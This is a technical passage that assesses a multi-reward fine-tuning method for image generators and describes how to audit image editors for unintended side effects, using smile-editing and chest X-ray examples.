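The problem is that nothing stops the optimisation at the right point for each prompt. The constant cannot be the cause, because it has no effect on the gradient. A squared distance to a reachable target would stop the optimisation, because its gradient shrinks to zero as the score approaches the target.

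The second proposed cause is weak reward models, which predict human choices poorly and so offer more shortcuts. On two sets of human preferences, ICT, which scores the match to the text, and HP, which scores human preference, each predicted 88% of choices correctly, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. ICT, HP and one of the two test sets come from earlier work by the paper's first author, so the comparison may favour these two models.

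The remedy first generates 50 pictures for each prompt and keeps those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other picture scores at least as well on every reward and better on at least one. Training then moves the generator's scores towards this frontier using optimal transport, which pairs current scores with frontier scores so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o checks for signs of damage. If it finds any, the procedure drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. It dropped HPS first, at step 200, after pictures became oversaturated and striped. Once only the strong rewards remain, the targets come from newly generated pictures.

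The paper compares each picture with one from the original generator and counts how often all the scores rise or fall together.

| Training | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICT only | 20.6% | 7.7% | 10.2% |
| CLIP only | 23.8% | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| HP only | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% |
| Weighted sum of all four | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Separate target for each prompt and reward | 28.3% | 10.8% | 6.7% |
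| Full method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |

These results only partly support the causal account. Giving each prompt its own targets, without optimal transport, did worse than the weighted sum on all four rewards together. ICT did no better than CLIP, although ICT predicts human choices far more accurately. The full method clearly works better than the alternatives, but the table does not show that it works for the proposed reasons. Even with the full method, 83% of pictures failed to improve on at least one score.

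Human experts preferred the full method to the original generator 76% of the time, and to training on HP alone 61% of the time. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/93, so each comparison may have had only 93 judgements. If so, the 95% interval for the 61% would run from about 51% to 71%, and the advantage over one well-chosen reward could be small.

### Testing whether the side effect has moved

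The comparison has to cover a range of strengths, because a remedy can look good simply by weakening the edit. *Surrogate Gradient Field for Latent Space Manipulation* (2021) did this by varying each editor's strength and plotting the share of successful edits against the average share of 47 other attributes that stayed the same. It then compared its own editor with InterFaceGAN by the area under the curve. Both scored 0.88 for smiles, but for baldness, which is closely tied to gender, its own editor scored 0.59 and InterFaceGAN 0.25. A test on smiles alone would not have shown this difference. The average is not very sensitive to single side effects, though, because one extra changed attribute lowers an edit's share of unchanged attributes by only about 2 percentage points.

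An auditor can test a remedy by running the editor with and without it at several strengths and comparing the off-target changes, first at equal target change and then at equal score. The first comparison shows whether the remedy reduces the side effects of a given edit. The second shows how the remedy affects users whose software stops at a fixed score. In the smile example, the remedy passes the first comparison but increases the change in lighting in the second, so the right response is to keep it and lower the score at which the editor stops. If an unprotected attribute changes more even at equal target change, the remedy has shifted side effects to that attribute.

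The auditor has to look for this in attributes the remedy did not use, with an evaluator it did not use either. One way is to split the list of attributes. With the 14 findings in Zhou's chest X-ray benchmark, the editor could protect seven while a classifier from another hospital measures all 14, then repeat the test protecting the other seven. Findings that overlap, such as edema and lung opacity, should go in the same half, because protecting one partly protects the other. If the remedy is a mask, the auditor can measure attributes inside it. If it is GARDO or a combination of rewards, the auditor can test it with held-out reward scores that were not used in the penalty, the targets or the choice of checkpoint.

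The remedy can cause changes of its own. RadEdit, for instance, lets the model redraw areas that neither mask covers. The auditor therefore needs to repeat the null edit with the remedy switched on, and can compare the result with the null edit from before the remedy. During training, Afaq and Raza include requests to change nothing. When they removed the objective for these requests, unrequested changes in real edits rose from 0.8% to 2.1%.

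### When an edit should stall

Under a strong restriction, the target sometimes stops changing, as happened when Zhou strengthened the constraint on the other findings. If the model cannot change the target alone, a stalled edit is the right result, because loosening the restriction would raise the score only by changing an attribute that the user wanted to keep. The software should then return the last acceptable picture and report that it could not complete the request.

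Before accepting that result, the auditor should check that the restriction is reasonable. Fluid around the lungs is itself a white area, so an editor cannot add much of it while holding the score for "any unusually white area" constant. The auditor should remove that score from the protected list because a change in it is a legitimate consequence of the edit.

If the list is sound, real pictures can help show whether the guiding model or the generator is at fault. About 1% of the X-rays in RadEdit's pneumothorax data show a drain without a pneumothorax, so the combination is possible even though an editor may not produce it. If the guiding model scores such pictures incorrectly, it needs replacing or retraining. If it scores them correctly but the generator cannot make them, the generator needs more examples of that combination or a mask that separates the two attributes.
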